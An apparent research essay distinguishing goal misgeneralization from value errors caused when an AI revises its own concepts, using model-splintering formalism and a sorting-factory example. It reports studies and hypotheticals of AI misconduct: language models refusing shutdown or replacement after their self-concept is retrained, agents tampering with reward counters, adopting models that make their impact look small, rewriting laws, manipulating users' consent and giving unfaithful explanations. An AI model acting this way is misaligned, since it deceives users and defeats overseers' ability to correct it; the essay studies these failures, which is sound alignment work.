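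The same thing happens with more important concepts. People usually apply the concept of a person to whole human beings. A system that describes minds in terms of brain regions and abilities has to decide whether a chimpanzee is a person. Chimpanzees have a smaller frontal cortex than humans and some ability to plan and empathize, but no language like ours. People could agree on those facts and still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter. Any definition of "person" in terms of brain regions will include chimpanzees or exclude them, so whoever writes the definition makes a moral decision, perhaps without meaning to. An agent could ask its overseers about such cases if it recognized them.

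Keeping a concept's old extension isn't always right either. Pärnpuu points out that some societies a few hundred years ago didn't include slaves in the concept "person". A machine that had kept that concept unchanged would be a disaster today.

In an online debate, *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, one participant argues that an agent that chooses between plans by how many diamonds they produce won't adopt a utility function that produces none. This is a good argument that a capable agent would resist an obvious change of goal, but it is less helpful with carbon-14. To compare the two definitions of diamond, the agent has to count the diamonds that each would lead to, which it can't do without a definition.

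Safety rules can have the same problem. *Low impact agency* (2023) discusses agents whose designers want them to change the world as little as possible. Such an agent has to measure its impact with its own world model, so its concept of low impact may stop working when the model improves. Armstrong calls this model splintering. The agent also has an incentive to adopt a model in which its impact looks small, whatever its real effects are.

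### Kinds of revision

Pärnpuu argues that researchers had treated ontology change as one problem when it is several, some much harder than others. In the easiest cases, the new model is more detailed and each old concept corresponds to one new concept. A "bridge law" then connects the two, as when physicists identify heat with the motion of molecules. Bridge laws fail for a concept like pain, because different brain states can produce it in different people, and a chimpanzee's pain may differ physically from theirs. An agent that identified pain with one pattern of brain activity would overlook the others.

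Pärnpuu thinks the hardest cases come when a new theory completely replaces the old concepts. Newton and Einstein both used the word "mass", but Pärnpuu follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend in holding that their two concepts have no logical connection, even though both theories explain the motion of the planets. This view may overstate the danger for many goals. The two theories agree almost exactly at everyday speeds, so a machine that weighs flour could switch from one to the other with no noticeable effect.

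Sometimes a system's world model expands to cover more of its surroundings while the level of detail stays the same. Pärnpuu changes de Blanc's corridor into a four-by-four grid, in which the agent can move only along the second row and wants to reach the right end. Then the first row turns out to have a fifth square. The agent's own row hasn't changed, but it is no longer obvious whether "the right end" means the last square in that row or the new square, which the agent can't reach.

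Another of Pärnpuu's examples is an agent that drives people to work because this helps the economy. It learns astronomy, sees that one car journey makes almost no difference to the universe, and may lose interest in driving. The calculation for the diamond maximizer suggests that this discovery alone wouldn't stop it from driving. Driving can still rank above the agent's other options when its effect is tiny, so the agent would give it up only if the larger universe offered something better to do.

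Pärnpuu thinks an agent should sometimes consider a wider context. For example, a language program that has worked only with letters should take account of punctuation after discovering it, because that helps the program do what its designers wanted. Pärnpuu suggests that the agent could simulate its old and revised models and keep the one that achieves the original goal more often. But this requires a measure of success that the revision hasn't affected, and Pärnpuu admits that a damaged measure might keep producing results without any sign of error.

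People's concepts can also change while the system's stay the same. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that "helpfulness" is a different concept in a world full of AI-generated misinformation, and that AI systems themselves cause such changes. One could reply that the concept is the same and only the best way to be helpful has changed. Either way, a system that kept its old idea of helpfulness would err because it failed to revise a concept.

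Finally, a better model may contain nothing that corresponds to the old concept. Pärnpuu imagines someone in the Middle Ages building a machine to eradicate disease and telling it that witches are the cause. The machine kills the people it takes for witches until it notices that disease hasn't declined. No bridge law connects witches to bacteria. If the machine's real goal is less disease, it can stop hunting witches and study bacteria, and the better model has corrected a terrible mistake. But if it values removing witches for its own sake, it is in the same position as the diamond maximizer, and might go on hunting them because there is a small chance that they exist.

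Pärnpuu treats this as a special case, because the fault was in the original goal. The example still shows that it matters whether a system wants something for its own sake or only as a means. A concept that serves only as a means can disappear without affecting the goal.

### Revision without a discovery

A system can revise its concepts without learning anything new about the world, so concept revision may become a problem sooner than thought experiments about quarks suggest. The system may only find a faster way to compute something it can already compute. Suppose a diamond-making machine identifies diamond by checking the bonds between atoms, which is slow. It detects that every diamond it has handled conducts heat extremely well, and almost nothing else it has handled does, so it starts to test for heat conduction instead. If its goal comes to depend on the faster test, it may start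 making moissanite, a crystal of silicon and carbon that conducts heat well enough to pass as diamond on many of the thermal testers jewellers use.

Designers often want a system's world model to leave out details it doesn't need. Abel and Ho describe research on "value equivalent" models, which omit whatever doesn't affect the value of the system's plans. These models are inaccurate, but the system can still plan well with them. The omissions are safe for the goals and actions the system had when it simplified its model. A map without bike paths works for choosing a driving route, but it's a poor guide to where a driver should look out for cyclists.

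### How bad the result could be

In 2011 Armstrong ranked the possible outcomes of a crisis like this by how dangerous they would be, in a typology that Pärnpuu reproduces. If the world becomes incomprehensible to the AI, there is no danger, though Armstrong thought this very unlikely. If its utility function is so scrambled that the AI can't influence the result, the danger is low. If the function is scrambled but the AI can still influence the result, the danger is very high, although people may be able to detect the change. Armstrong rated a utility function that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added as the most dangerous, because the change would be difficult to detect. With only a little noise the danger is still high, but some precautions might still work.

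These ratings are Armstrong's judgments, and the low ones may be too optimistic. An AI that can barely influence its utility might still go to great lengths for a tiny chance to do so, as the diamond maximizer would. Parts of a system might also keep running effectively after its main goal no longer directed them. But Armstrong's point about detection is plausible. If the fish-oil machine began inspecting furniture, someone would stop it the same day, but it could skip one kind of oil for years before anyone noticed.

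### Experiments

The evidence for these claims is argument and toy models. Of these examples, only the corridor, which had five places, included a computation.

Some working agents build their own ontologies. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. The agent infers object types, their properties and relations, and possible goals. The agent in *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) builds a symbolic model of its world and looks for new structure to add. Its goals are logical formulas written in its model's existing terms, so a goal's meaning could change if the agent later redefined one of those terms. Both papers are about learning a model, not about whether a goal survives when the model changes.

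No published experiment seems to have let a system improve its own concepts and then checked whether its goal still picked out the same things on the same inputs. In the closest experiment, reported in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) changed what a language model's "I" refers to. They trained versions of five open-weight models, each to identify with one of five things: its exact parameters, the process currently running, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues about what it was and when it would cease to exist. Another AI model checked that the dialogues contained no preferences, intentions or value judgments.

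The researchers then gave the original and retrained models the same scenarios, in which a maintainer proposed to end one of the five things and leave the others alone. Each retrained model was more likely than the original to refuse when the proposal would end whatever it now identified with. The refusal rate rose by 52 percentage points for the running process, 45 for the parameters, 27 for the family, 24 for the preferences and 8 for the goal. It fell in 14 of the other 20 combinations of model and proposal, so the retrained models hadn't become more resistant in general.

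In another scenario, whether a model approved of being replaced depended heavily on what its concept of "I" covered. A maintainer wants to shut the model down, delete its parameters and give its work to a substitute. Models that identified with their parameters still counted a copy with the same parameters as "I". They approved 74% of the time if the substitute was an identical copy and 18% of the time if it was an unrelated model. Models that identified with the running process, which would end in either case, approved only 11% and 5% of the time, respectively. The original models approved 47% and 58% of the time.

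The dialogues described when the model would end but never stated that this would be bad. The simplest explanation is that the models already had some tendency to avoid ending, and training directed it at a new object. If so, changing the concept redirected an existing goal while the test inputs stayed the same. This differs from *Social Priors* (2026), where fine-tuning gives a model a false belief about its users and so changes how far it trusts them.

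But Hao and Ho trained each version only once, and they recorded choices between listed options, not actions. The models may also have been working out what a character with that identity would say. And the researchers chose the new concepts themselves. None of the five describes a language model more accurately than the others, so the experiment can't show whether a system that came to understand itself better would redirect its goals in the same way.

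## The view that these are two problems

The case for treating goal misgeneralization and concept-revision value error as two problems starts from the contrast between a fault that new inputs expose and one that the system acquires. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, the agents had not changed, and they went wrong by doing what they had always done. Hao and Ho instead kept the test scenarios the same and retrained their language models, which then answered differently.

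### Holtman's exchange with Armstrong

Koen Holtman made this argument in a comment on Armstrong's original account of model splintering, the breakdown of old concepts when a system moves to another world model. Armstrong first asked what an AI should do when its inputs are very unlike its training data, and later asked what it should do if a better model splinters its reward function. Holtman replied that these are different questions and only weakly linked.

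Holtman's example is a classifier that labels small colour pictures as cats or dogs. In Armstrong's notation, its features F are a symbol for every possible picture, plus the symbols "cat" and "dog", and Q gives the probability that a given picture shows a cat. All the cats in its training pictures are black and all the dogs are white, so it learns to judge by colour. Then it receives pictures of white cats and black dogs. F and Q haven't changed, so if it calls the white cats dogs, the cause can't be a refinement of its model.

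This F has a symbol for each of the 2^240,000 possible pictures of 100 by 100 pixels in 24-bit colour, so the classifier's ontology already includes every white cat anyone could show it. A real classifier may use far fewer features, perhaps little more than "mostly black" and "mostly white", but those would also stay the same when the classifier was shown white cats. The argument depends on whether F changes, not on its size.

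Holtman concluded that a system causes its own splintering, whereas moving out of distribution is something that happens to it. Holtman also offered a weaker version, in which splintering is one kind of damage that either unfamiliar inputs or certain updates to the system can cause. Some of Armstrong's measures of splintering would respond to both causes, and others only to updates.

Armstrong asked why the distinction matters, since ideas for dealing with one situation may also work for the other. Holtman answered that the two problems are prevented in different ways. If the danger comes from unfamiliar inputs, designers can improve the system's environment or help the system detect when its inputs drift from the training data. If the danger comes from updates, they can change the learning system to make harmful updates less likely. Holtman agreed that once a system is in trouble, the options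 may be much the same, such as switching it off.

Armstrong replied that the interesting options were the ones an agent could take by itself when it suspected trouble, ideally without anyone turning it off. So the two were partly concerned with different stages of a failure. An agent that stops to ask for help may not need to know why it is confused, but the people who build the next agent do. (Armstrong later placed everything from a repainted car to a change of ontology on one continuum, in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).)

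### A safeguard against only one of the failures

One of Holtman's own proposals shows how much prevention can differ between the two problems. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) considers agents whose world models are almost black boxes. Designers can't read such a model, so they can't safely write a goal in terms of its concepts. Holtman has them write the goal in terms of predicted sensor readings instead.

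This takes two functions. The function *sr* extracts the sensor readings from a state of the agent's real surroundings, and *srp* extracts the matching readings from a state of the agent's model. Holtman counts a model as reasonable only if the two sets of readings approximately match, both now and one step after any action the agent might take. The reward function uses only what *srp* extracts. In Armstrong's notation, the goal refers to a small subset of F, and every refined model must keep that subset. The agent can then rebuild the rest of its ontology without losing track of what its goal refers to. According to Holtman, ordinary reinforcement learning typically has a minimal version of this, in which only the reward signal and the agent's actions must stay linked to the real world.

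For example, an agent's reward might depend on the number that a paperclip counter sends to its processor. Even if the agent learned a great deal of metallurgy, its reward would still depend on that same number. Holtman acknowledges that the agent might get a high number by tampering with the counter, which is the drawback de Blanc saw in goals about inputs.

The design also doesn't correct a goal that was wrong from the start. Suppose the counter is magnetic and the factory switches to plastic clips. The agent's goal still refers to the same readings, but the readings no longer track what the factory wants. Holtman's cat classifier has the same weakness. It learned to sort by colour even though its features never change and are raw pixels, which are about as close to sensor readings as features can be.

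### Changed meanings and changed statistics

Austin Spizzirri reaches a similar distinction from philosophy. *The Specification Trap* argues that any fixed statement of values will come to fit the world badly, because AI systems change the world that people wrote the statement for. Spizzirri contrasts this with ordinary distribution shift, which is statistical, so people can in principle detect it and correct it by retraining on new data. Spizzirri argues that retraining on new preferences doesn't help when the categories themselves change meaning, because people express those preferences in the old categories.

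Suppose designers train a system to value transparency, which they understand as explaining its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparency" could now mean that an explanation is clear or that it is faithful to the system's reasoning. If raters keep scoring explanations for clarity, more ratings won't teach the system to be faithful.

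Spizzirri's other example is consent. An assistant must get its user's explicit approval before doing anything with serious consequences. It becomes part of the user's life and builds an emotional rapport with them, partly because trusting users are easier to assist. The user then approves things they would once have refused. The assistant has the approval its designers asked for, but it may have manipulated the user into giving it.

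Both examples could also look like goal misgeneralization. When the system's explanations were still simple, the clear ones may also have been faithful, so a system that learned to be clear would have looked transparent. As it became more skilled, it produced explanations that were clear but not faithful, which separated the two goals. Spizzirri replies that the designers can't have intended one meaning over the other, because the distinction didn't exist when they wrote the goal. This is hard to accept for these two concepts, because people knew that a fluent explanation can be false, and courts cancelled gifts made under undue influence, long before AI assistants existed.

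Retraining on new data would help if the raters started to score faithfulness separately and had some way to check it. Spizzirri treats continual updating as the most important objection and calls it partly correct, but argues that present methods update the content of a value specification without changing its conceptual framework.

One can still make the narrower claim that more data of the old kind can correct the weight a system gives to a category it already has, but can't supply a category that the data don't mark. More such data could correct the flight assistant that wrongly favored night flights, for example. Remedies for the two cases therefore have to provide different things, but this difference doesn't exactly match the one between concept-revision errors and goal misgeneralization. In Spizzirri's examples, the meaning changes because AI has changed people's circumstances, and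 the system needn't have revised any concept of its own.

### The crossed comparison

Formal work on goal misgeneralization often has no way to represent a change in the system. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the dangerous kind of shift using two distributions over the levels of an environment, one for training and one for deployment. Levels where the true goal and the proxy differ by at least a set amount have probability α in training and a higher probability β in deployment. The researchers are mainly interested in cases where α is close to zero and β is close to one. The true goal, the proxy and the set of possible levels stay the same throughout.

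A crossed comparison varies both the system and the inputs. An overseer keeps a copy of the old system and a batch of old inputs, then runs the old and new systems on both the old and new inputs. This gives four results, which can be compared in pairs that differ only in the system or only in the inputs.

*Disguised Queries*, a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, describes a factory worker who sorts objects from a conveyor belt into two bins, one for red cubes called "rubes" and one for blue egg-shaped objects called "bleggs". Armstrong reuses these objects to explain splintering, in a version where rubes contain palladium and bleggs contain vanadium.

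Suppose a machine has to pick out the rubes, and the people who run the factory use "rube" to mean any red cube, whatever is inside it. Batch A has 500 red cubes and 500 blue eggs. Of the cubes, 480 contain palladium and 20 contain vanadium. Batch B has 400 red cubes, 500 blue eggs and 100 red eggs, which the machine has never encountered. Of the cubes in this batch, 384 contain palladium and 16 contain vanadium. All the eggs in both batches contain vanadium.

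The old machine selects red things. The new machine has learned about metals and rebound its goal to palladium, so it selects anything that contains palladium. An error is a red cube that a machine leaves behind or any other object that it selects. The numbers of errors are:

| | Batch A (old inputs) | Batch B (new inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Old machine (selects red things) | 0 | 100 |
| New machine (selects palladium things) | 20 | 16 |

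The old machine makes no errors on batch A, because every red thing there is a cube. On batch B it also selects the 100 red eggs. This is goal misgeneralization, since the machine's goal was always "red things" and only the inputs changed. The new machine makes 20 errors on batch A because it leaves behind the red cubes that contain vanadium. This is a concept-revision value error, since every object in the batch is the same as before. So each cause can produce errors without the other.

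A critic could accept this and say, as in Holtman's weaker version, that one problem has two causes. But a safeguard against one cause may not affect the other. If the factory bans updates, it keeps the old machine, which avoids the 20 errors on batch A but makes 100 on batch B. If the factory instead removes red eggs from the belt, the old machine makes no errors on batch B, but the new machine still leaves 16 cubes behind.

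The table also shows that a revision can repair a misgeneralized goal. The new machine does not select the red eggs because they contain no palladium, which cuts the errors on batch B from 100 to 16. This is partly luck, because the new machine's goal is no more about cubes than the old one's, and metal happened to separate cubes from eggs better than colour did. If the red eggs had contained palladium, the new machine would have selected all of them and made 116 errors.

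The usual before-and-after comparison could easily mislead an overseer, because it includes only the old machine's 0 errors on batch A and the new machine's 16 on batch B. The overseer might naturally blame the update and restore the old machine, which would raise errors to 100.

### Dividing the blame

When the machine and the inputs have both changed, one can ask how many of the 16 extra errors are due to each change. The answer depends on which change one considers first. Let *e*(*s*, *x*) be the number of errors that machine *s* makes on batch *x*. Changing the inputs first and then the machine gives

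shift: *e*(old, B) − *e*(old, A) = 100 − 0 = +100

revision: *e*(new, B) − *e*(old, B) = 16 − 100 = −84

Changing the machine first and then the inputs gives

revision: *e*(new, A) − *e*(old, A) = 20 − 0 = +20

shift: *e*(new, B) − *e*(new, A) = 16 − 20 = −4

Both calculations add up to 16, but the harmful change is different in each. Averaging over the two orders gives +48 for the shift and −32 for the revision.

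Statisticians have similar methods for explaining why a model does worse in a new place. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) considers a model trained on data from West Virginia and used in Maryland. The model may make more errors in Maryland because the mix of cases is different, or because the same kind of case has a different right answer there. To separate these causes, the method compares the model's performance in the two states on the same mix of cases, limited to kinds that occur in both. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) relates such methods to the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists have used since 1973 to divide gaps between groups, such as pay gaps, in a similar way.

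When a change has several causes, *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each cause's contribution over every possible order of the causes. With two causes, this average gives the +48 and −32. The paper also notes that some shifts have no effect on performance and others improve it, so a negative share isn't an arithmetic error.

These methods apply to one model while the data around it change. The crossed comparison uses the same arithmetic but also lets the system change. This makes part of the comparison easier, because an overseer can give both versions of the system exactly the same objects, whereas an economist can't rerun a person's career with a different sex.

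The averages don't favour either order, but they don't show what happened to particular objects. All 16 errors that the new machine makes on batch B are red cubes containing vanadium, and the old machine would have selected every one of them. The revision caused those 16 errors and prevented 100 others, which gives the −84. An average of −32 could lead someone to think that the revision did no harm. The −4 is also misleading, because the new machine leaves behind 4% of the red cubes in both batches and batch B just has fewer of them.

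Sometimes neither change would do much harm alone. Ngo and colleagues describe a planner with a biased reward model. If its predictions improved, the old and new versions might both behave well on familiar inputs, and the old version might predict too poorly to do much damage on new ones. The serious errors would then appear only when the new version met the new inputs. A crossed comparison would reveal this pattern, but blaming one change rather than the other would be arbitrary.

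As with Gemma's new refusals, an error an update produces needn't come from a revised concept. The description of the factory example includes the rule each machine follows, but nobody can simply look up the rule a neural network follows.

### The standard for an error

All these counts depend on the assumption that people want red cubes. This is a natural assumption for the red eggs, and it is built into the definitions of goal misgeneralization. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. both judge behaviour on new inputs by the goal people intended in training. Their definitions treat that goal as fixed, even though people may have trouble saying what it was. If people meant red cubes, the machine was wrong to select a red egg.

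The 20 cubes containing vanadium are harder to judge. The new machine has learned something about them that people may not have known when they decided what "rube" meant, and people might revise the concept if they learned it too. If the factory sells red cubes as ornaments, the metal inside doesn't matter and the machine was wrong to leave the 20 behind. But if the factory melts rubes down for palladium, its owners may decide they never wanted those cubes. They had said "red cubes" because they could see colour and shape but not metal.

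*Disguised Queries* is about this kind of case. MinibearRex (2012), in *Seq Rerun Disguised Queries*, reposts a summary that uses the example of whether a baby boy is a "man". The answer may be yes if the real question is whether hemlock would be bad for him, and no if it is whether he would make a good husband. Similarly, whether a cube containing vanadium is a rube depends on what the factory uses rubes for.

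Suppose the owners decide that only red cubes containing palladium are rubes. The old machine now makes 20 errors on batch A and 116 on batch B, and the new machine makes none on either. The 20 cubes in batch A that were the new machine's errors are now the old machine's, although neither the machines nor the cubes have changed. So people's standard can vary, as well as the inputs and the system. Spizzirri's examples mostly concern changes in the standard.

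The owners' new standard isn't necessarily the right one. Learning that some red cubes contain vanadium gives them a reason to reconsider only if the metal is relevant to what they want.

New inputs can also put the standard in doubt. The sorter in *Disguised Queries* finds a purple blegg. If nobody has decided where purple eggs go, a machine that puts one in either bin hasn't clearly gone against anyone's intention. The asymmetry is therefore a matter of degree. Many new inputs, like the red eggs, are clearly covered by the concept people already have. A revised ontology is more likely to raise doubts about the concept itself, because it draws distinctions that people hadn't considered.

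In the account that Holtman was answering, Armstrong made a related distinction between definite preferences that people haven't expressed in enough detail and preferences that are undefined. An AI can learn the first kind from more feedback, but more feedback won't be enough for the second. Towards the end of their exchange, Holtman suggested that Armstrong was mainly interested in changes to human concepts. If people begin to split up a moral word they have long used, an agent has to find out and then decide how to remain aligned.

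An overseer therefore needs different evidence to judge the two failures. For the red eggs, asking the owners what they meant by "rube" may be enough. For the cubes containing vanadium, the overseer has to tell the owners about the metals and find out whether they still want all the red cubes. Before the owners answer, the overseer can use a crossed comparison to count disagreements between the machines without calling any of them errors. The old and new machines treat 20 objects differently in batch A and 116 in batch B, whatever the owners decide a rube is.

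## The view that these are one problem

Armstrong thinks the red eggs and the cubes containing vanadium raise the same question, which is how to extend a concept to cases its teachers never had to tell apart. The factory's owners taught the machine the word "rube" with objects that were red and cubic and nearly always contained palladium, so nobody had to decide which of those properties mattered. Either new objects or new knowledge about old objects can force that decision.

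In the 2022 AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, asked whether people extend concepts only when they learn how the world works, or also when they go somewhere slightly different. Armstrong put both cases on one continuum. At one end, someone paints a car a new colour and it is obviously still a car. At the other end, the ontology changes and it may be unclear what to do.

Cases along this continuum differ mostly in how many sensible ways there are to carry a concept over. A change of ontology can be easy by this measure. For example, the concept of energy changed a little in the move from Newtonian physics to relativity, but it had one clear successor. The concept of temperature has two successors: the quantity physicists define from energy and entropy, and the feeling of being hot or cold.

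A change of circumstances can be hard even if everyone keeps the same concepts. Armstrong's slides for the talk *"Generalised" models* give the example of a Croatian communist in the 1980s who was also a Yugoslav nationalist. While Yugoslavia held together, such a person could be loyal to Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia at once. When it broke up, these loyalties conflicted, and the person's earlier life may not have settled which came first.

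### Refinement

Armstrong's *Generalised models*, a series of posts that begins with the one Holtman answered, develops the notation M = {F, E, Q}, with features F, environments E and predictions Q. A new model M′ = {F′, E′, Q′} is a refinement of M if it meets two conditions. First, it must cover everything the old model covered, which means that a map q takes a subset E₀′ of the new environments onto all the old ones. Second, its predictions, translated into the old terms through q, must be at least as good as the old predictions, where "good" can mean accurate, simple or some mixture.

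Armstrong's main example starts from the ideal gas law, which treats all gases alike. The van der Waals equation allows for the space that molecules take up and for the attraction between them, which differ from gas to gas:

ideal: *p* = *ncT* / *V*

van der Waals: *p* = *ncT* / (*V* − *nb*) − *an*²/*V*²

*p* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *T* the temperature, *n* the number of moles and *c* the gas constant, while *a* and *b* are numbers that depend on the gas. For one mole at 300 kelvin in 25 litres, the ideal law gives 0.998 bar. The van der Waals equation gives 0.997 for nitrogen and 0.994 for carbon dioxide, so the ideal law is nearly right under ordinary conditions. In a one-litre tank, the ideal law gives 24.9 bar, while the van der Waals equation gives 24.6 for nitrogen and 22.4 for carbon dioxide.

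The old model had one environment for "a mole at 300 kelvin in 25 litres". The new model has a separate one for each gas, and q maps them all to the old one by dropping the gas's identity. A goal such as "keep the tank below 20 bar" carries over easily to the new model because pressure is still a feature.

The definition also covers much smaller changes. A system can keep its features and environments and improve only its predictions. It can keep its features and apply them more widely, as physicists did when they extended Newton's mechanics from the Earth to the solar system. It can also add features, as physicists did when they added electromagnetism to Newton's mechanics. Formally, each of these changes is a move from one model to a better one.

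### Refactoring and splintering

Let R be a reward function that uses the old model's features. A refactoring of R is a reward function R′ for the new model that agrees with R on everything the old model covered:

R′(e′) = R(q(e′)) for every e′ in E₀′

A refactoring can take any value outside E₀′, so there are usually many of them. Suppose every rube in training is a smooth red cube that doesn't glow in the dark, and every blegg is a furry blue egg that does. On these objects, a reward for being red agrees with a reward for being a cube, for being smooth or for not glowing. It also agrees with any weighted mixture of the four whose weights add up to 1. One of Armstrong's mixtures gives +1 for being a cube, +½ each for being smooth and not glowing, and −1 for being red. It penalizes redness but still gives every training rube a score of 1 and every training blegg a score of 0.

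Some refactorings are silly. If one more ordinary rube arrives, the rule "red things, except that one" still agrees with the old reward on all the old cases. If such rules counted, any change to the world would make the goal ambiguous. Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings, which are simple to express in the new features and closely match the old reward. A refinement splinters the reward if it leaves no natural refactoring, or several that disagree.

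In the fish-oil inspector's new zoology, no category is both simple and consistent with the old orders. "Fish, whales and porpoises" matches the orders but is an awkward grouping in the new model, while the zoologists' "fish" is simple but gives a different answer for whales.

Filan pressed Armstrong about silly rules in the AXRP interview. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, keeps getting longer, so any goal could in principle reverse itself when the next block arrives. Armstrong agreed that this kind of splintering happens constantly, but replied that the number of acceptable extensions doesn't grow with the number of possible ones. One should ignore the reversal unless there is some sign that a person's wishes depend on the length of the blockchain. Armstrong also acknowledged that people use their own judgement to decide which changes are relevant, so the formal definition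 depends on a judgement it doesn't supply.

### New objects and new features

Armstrong gives a small example that varies the objects and the features separately. In training, every red object is a cube and every blue one is an egg. In the wider world, colour and shape are independent. One model has a feature for colour only, and another has features for colour and shape. The reward is defined on the training objects, where it counts the red ones. The table shows how the reward extends.

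| | Training objects only | All objects |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | "Count red things" | One natural extension: "count red things" |
| Colour and shape | "Count red things" and "count cubes" agree | "Count red things" and "count cubes" disagree |

The reward splinters only in the bottom right cell. A machine can reach that cell by meeting red eggs when it already has a feature for shape, or by acquiring that feature when red eggs are already around. The formal reason for treating the two failures as one problem is that ambiguity requires both a feature that could separate two goals and an object that does separate them, and the final ambiguity is the same whichever came last.

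*Reward splintering for AI design* describes the same pattern in a less artificial case. An AI talks to people, who then click to say whether they were happy with the conversation, and it gets the reward when they click that they were. The AI later adds a feature for smiling and notices that smiles match the reward almost perfectly. The feature behind the reward has now splintered, since the reward could depend on clicks or on smiles, but the reward itself has not, because whatever produces one also produces the other. The reward splinters too once people smile and leave without clicking, or click at random out of boredom.

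The AI's own actions can also break a correlation. In another example from *Reward splintering for AI design*, an AI has the job of enforcing the law, which it can't influence during training. Once it becomes powerful enough to change the law, it could rewrite the law to make enforcement easy and still satisfy the goal "enforce the law". Holtman's contrast between what happens to a system and what it does to itself fits this case badly, because the system changes the world and that change then exposes the goal.

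*Reward splintering for AI design* also proposes a measure of how far a reward has splintered. Each candidate reward *r* gets a weight *f*(*r*), which is larger if *r* is simple and fits the training data. Let *m*(*r*) be the most the AI could expect to earn if it cared only about *r*. The measure is

Σ *f*(*r*) *m*(*r*) − *m*(Σ *f*(*r*) *r*)

The measure compares what the AI could earn by pursuing each candidate separately with what it could earn by pursuing them all together. Suppose clicks and smiles each have a weight of ½, and the AI's usual behavior gets both from 90% of people. If no other behavior does better on either, the measure is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The AI then discovers that nagging gets a click from everyone but a smile from only 20%, and that telling jokes until people leave gets a smile from everyone but a click from only 30%. It could now earn 1 on each candidate by pursuing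 them separately. The best single policy for the mixture is still its usual behavior, which earns 0.9, so the measure rises to 0.1. The measure would be the same whether the AI had met new people or had just learned to recognize a smile.

### One skill for every case

Armstrong has since widened the claim. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 31 August 2026) holds that most alignment failures are failures of value generalisation, the ability to extend values correctly to situations nobody has met before.

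The argument, most of which Armstrong had set out in an earlier post, begins with how people state goals. They use features of some model of the world, such as lives or money, which they can't define rigorously for every possible future. A powerful AI that tries to score well on an imperfect definition will search for unusual cases, where a high score is likely to diverge from what people wanted. Many familiar failures then look alike. When a measure stops working because it has become a target, someone has used a proxy in conditions where it no longer tracks the goal. When an AI seizes control of its own reward signal, the signal no longer measures what it used to.

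Safety methods rely on loosely defined concepts too. Suppose an AI has to follow the uncoerced wishes of a well-informed person. Pointing a gun at the person is plainly coercion. Saying "Do this or your child dies, no time to explain" sounds like coercion, but people would want to hear it if it were true and the AI hadn't created the danger. To apply the rule in unfamiliar conditions, the AI has to know how people would extend "uncoerced" and "well-informed". Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman make a similar point in a post about a formula meant to limit an AI's power and side effects, which works in typical situations but not in general.

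If all these failures come from extending a concept badly, one skill would help with all of them. Armstrong divides it into noticing that a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters to values, choosing which features to judge it by, and reaching a decision that the AI then criticizes and improves. None of these steps depends on whether the unfamiliarity came from the world or from the AI's own learning. A system with this skill could ask about a red egg and about a cube full of vanadium in much the same way. This makes the view quite attractive given Armstrong's interest in what an agent can do for itself, which Holtman's argument about prevention set aside.

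The claim about "most" failures is disputable. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that the main obstacles are not AIs that end up mistaken about what their supervisors want. An AI might apply the concept of suffering to new cases just as a thoughtful person would and still not care about suffering. Armstrong accepts that knowing which course people would think best is different from following it, and so wants the skill built into the AI's goals. This answers the objection only if someone can build it in.

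### What a shared definition leaves open

A definition that covers both failures doesn't show that they have the same causes, give the same warning signs or can be prevented in the same way. Armstrong told AXRP that the formalism might be too general, and that "universality properties in maths are cheap and easy". He said it was meant to ensure that any change of ontology could be expressed in one language, and that experiments would have to show whether it was useful for anything beyond clear thinking.

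A reader of the post with Gorman asked how splintering differs from underspecification, the familiar problem that a training method can return many predictors that do equally well. The question is fair, because the bottom right cell of the table describes underspecification applied to goals.

The formalism itself contains evidence that the warnings differ. In the top right cell, a machine that knows only colour takes every red egg, and its reward hasn't splintered, because there is only one natural way to extend it. If the owners wanted cubes, this is a clear case of goal misgeneralization, and the machine has no sign of it. The order of events also matters. If the machine first meets all the objects and later acquires a feature for shape, each step taken alone has one natural refactoring, "count red things", so neither seems ambiguous. Armstrong proposes comparing each new model directly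 with the training data instead of with the previous model, but this works only once the machine has a feature for shape.

Old inputs create a different difficulty. In Armstrong's version of the metals example, all the training rubes contain palladium, and rubes containing vanadium turn up only later. In the factory of the crossed comparison, however, 20 of the 500 red cubes in the old batch already contained vanadium. The old reward counted them, so any exact refactoring has to count them too. "Select palladium" leaves them out, so it isn't an exact refactoring. The machine that adopted it failed to preserve its goal on cases the goal already covered, rather than choosing wrongly among several faithful extensions of that goal.

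This gives the two-problem view a formal basis. A system can err inside E₀′, where the old reward determines the answer, or outside it, where the old reward does not. Rerunning old cases can catch only the errors inside E₀′.

Armstrong's definition requires a natural refactoring to match the old reward only approximately. "Select palladium" gives the wrong answer for 20 of the 1,000 objects in the old batch, or 2%. It counts as a candidate, and the reward has splintered, if the tolerance is 3% but not if it is 1%. A defender of the one-problem view can also argue that a learning system tends towards concepts that its features make simple, both when it settles on "red" in training and when it later replaces "red" with "palladium". This shared cause is plausible, but no experiment has compared the two cases.

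### A boundary that depends on notation

The two-problem view has its own weakness if it draws the line at new features, because whether a feature is new can depend on how the machine is described. Suppose one engineer describes the factory machine as having a feature for colour and later gaining one for metal. Another describes it as having a feature for metal from the start, with Q giving each object a 50% chance of containing metal until the machine learns better. Both descriptions fit the same machine and predict the same behaviour, but the machine revises its ontology under the first and only improves its predictions under the second.

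Holtman conceded in his exchange with Armstrong that one can describe any system in the second way. Most deep neural networks keep the same F, so if concept revision required a change in F, it could hardly happen in the systems that worry people most.

The same breakdown can even be described as a change in concepts or as no change. The post with Gorman considers an AI whose reward depends on detectors that measure a gas in the atmosphere, and which learns to tamper with its reward signal. One could say that the concept of the measured gas has broken down, or that every concept is intact and the signal no longer correlates with the reward it stood for. According to the post, this is because most labels name bundles of correlated features, so a label fails whenever those correlations break down.

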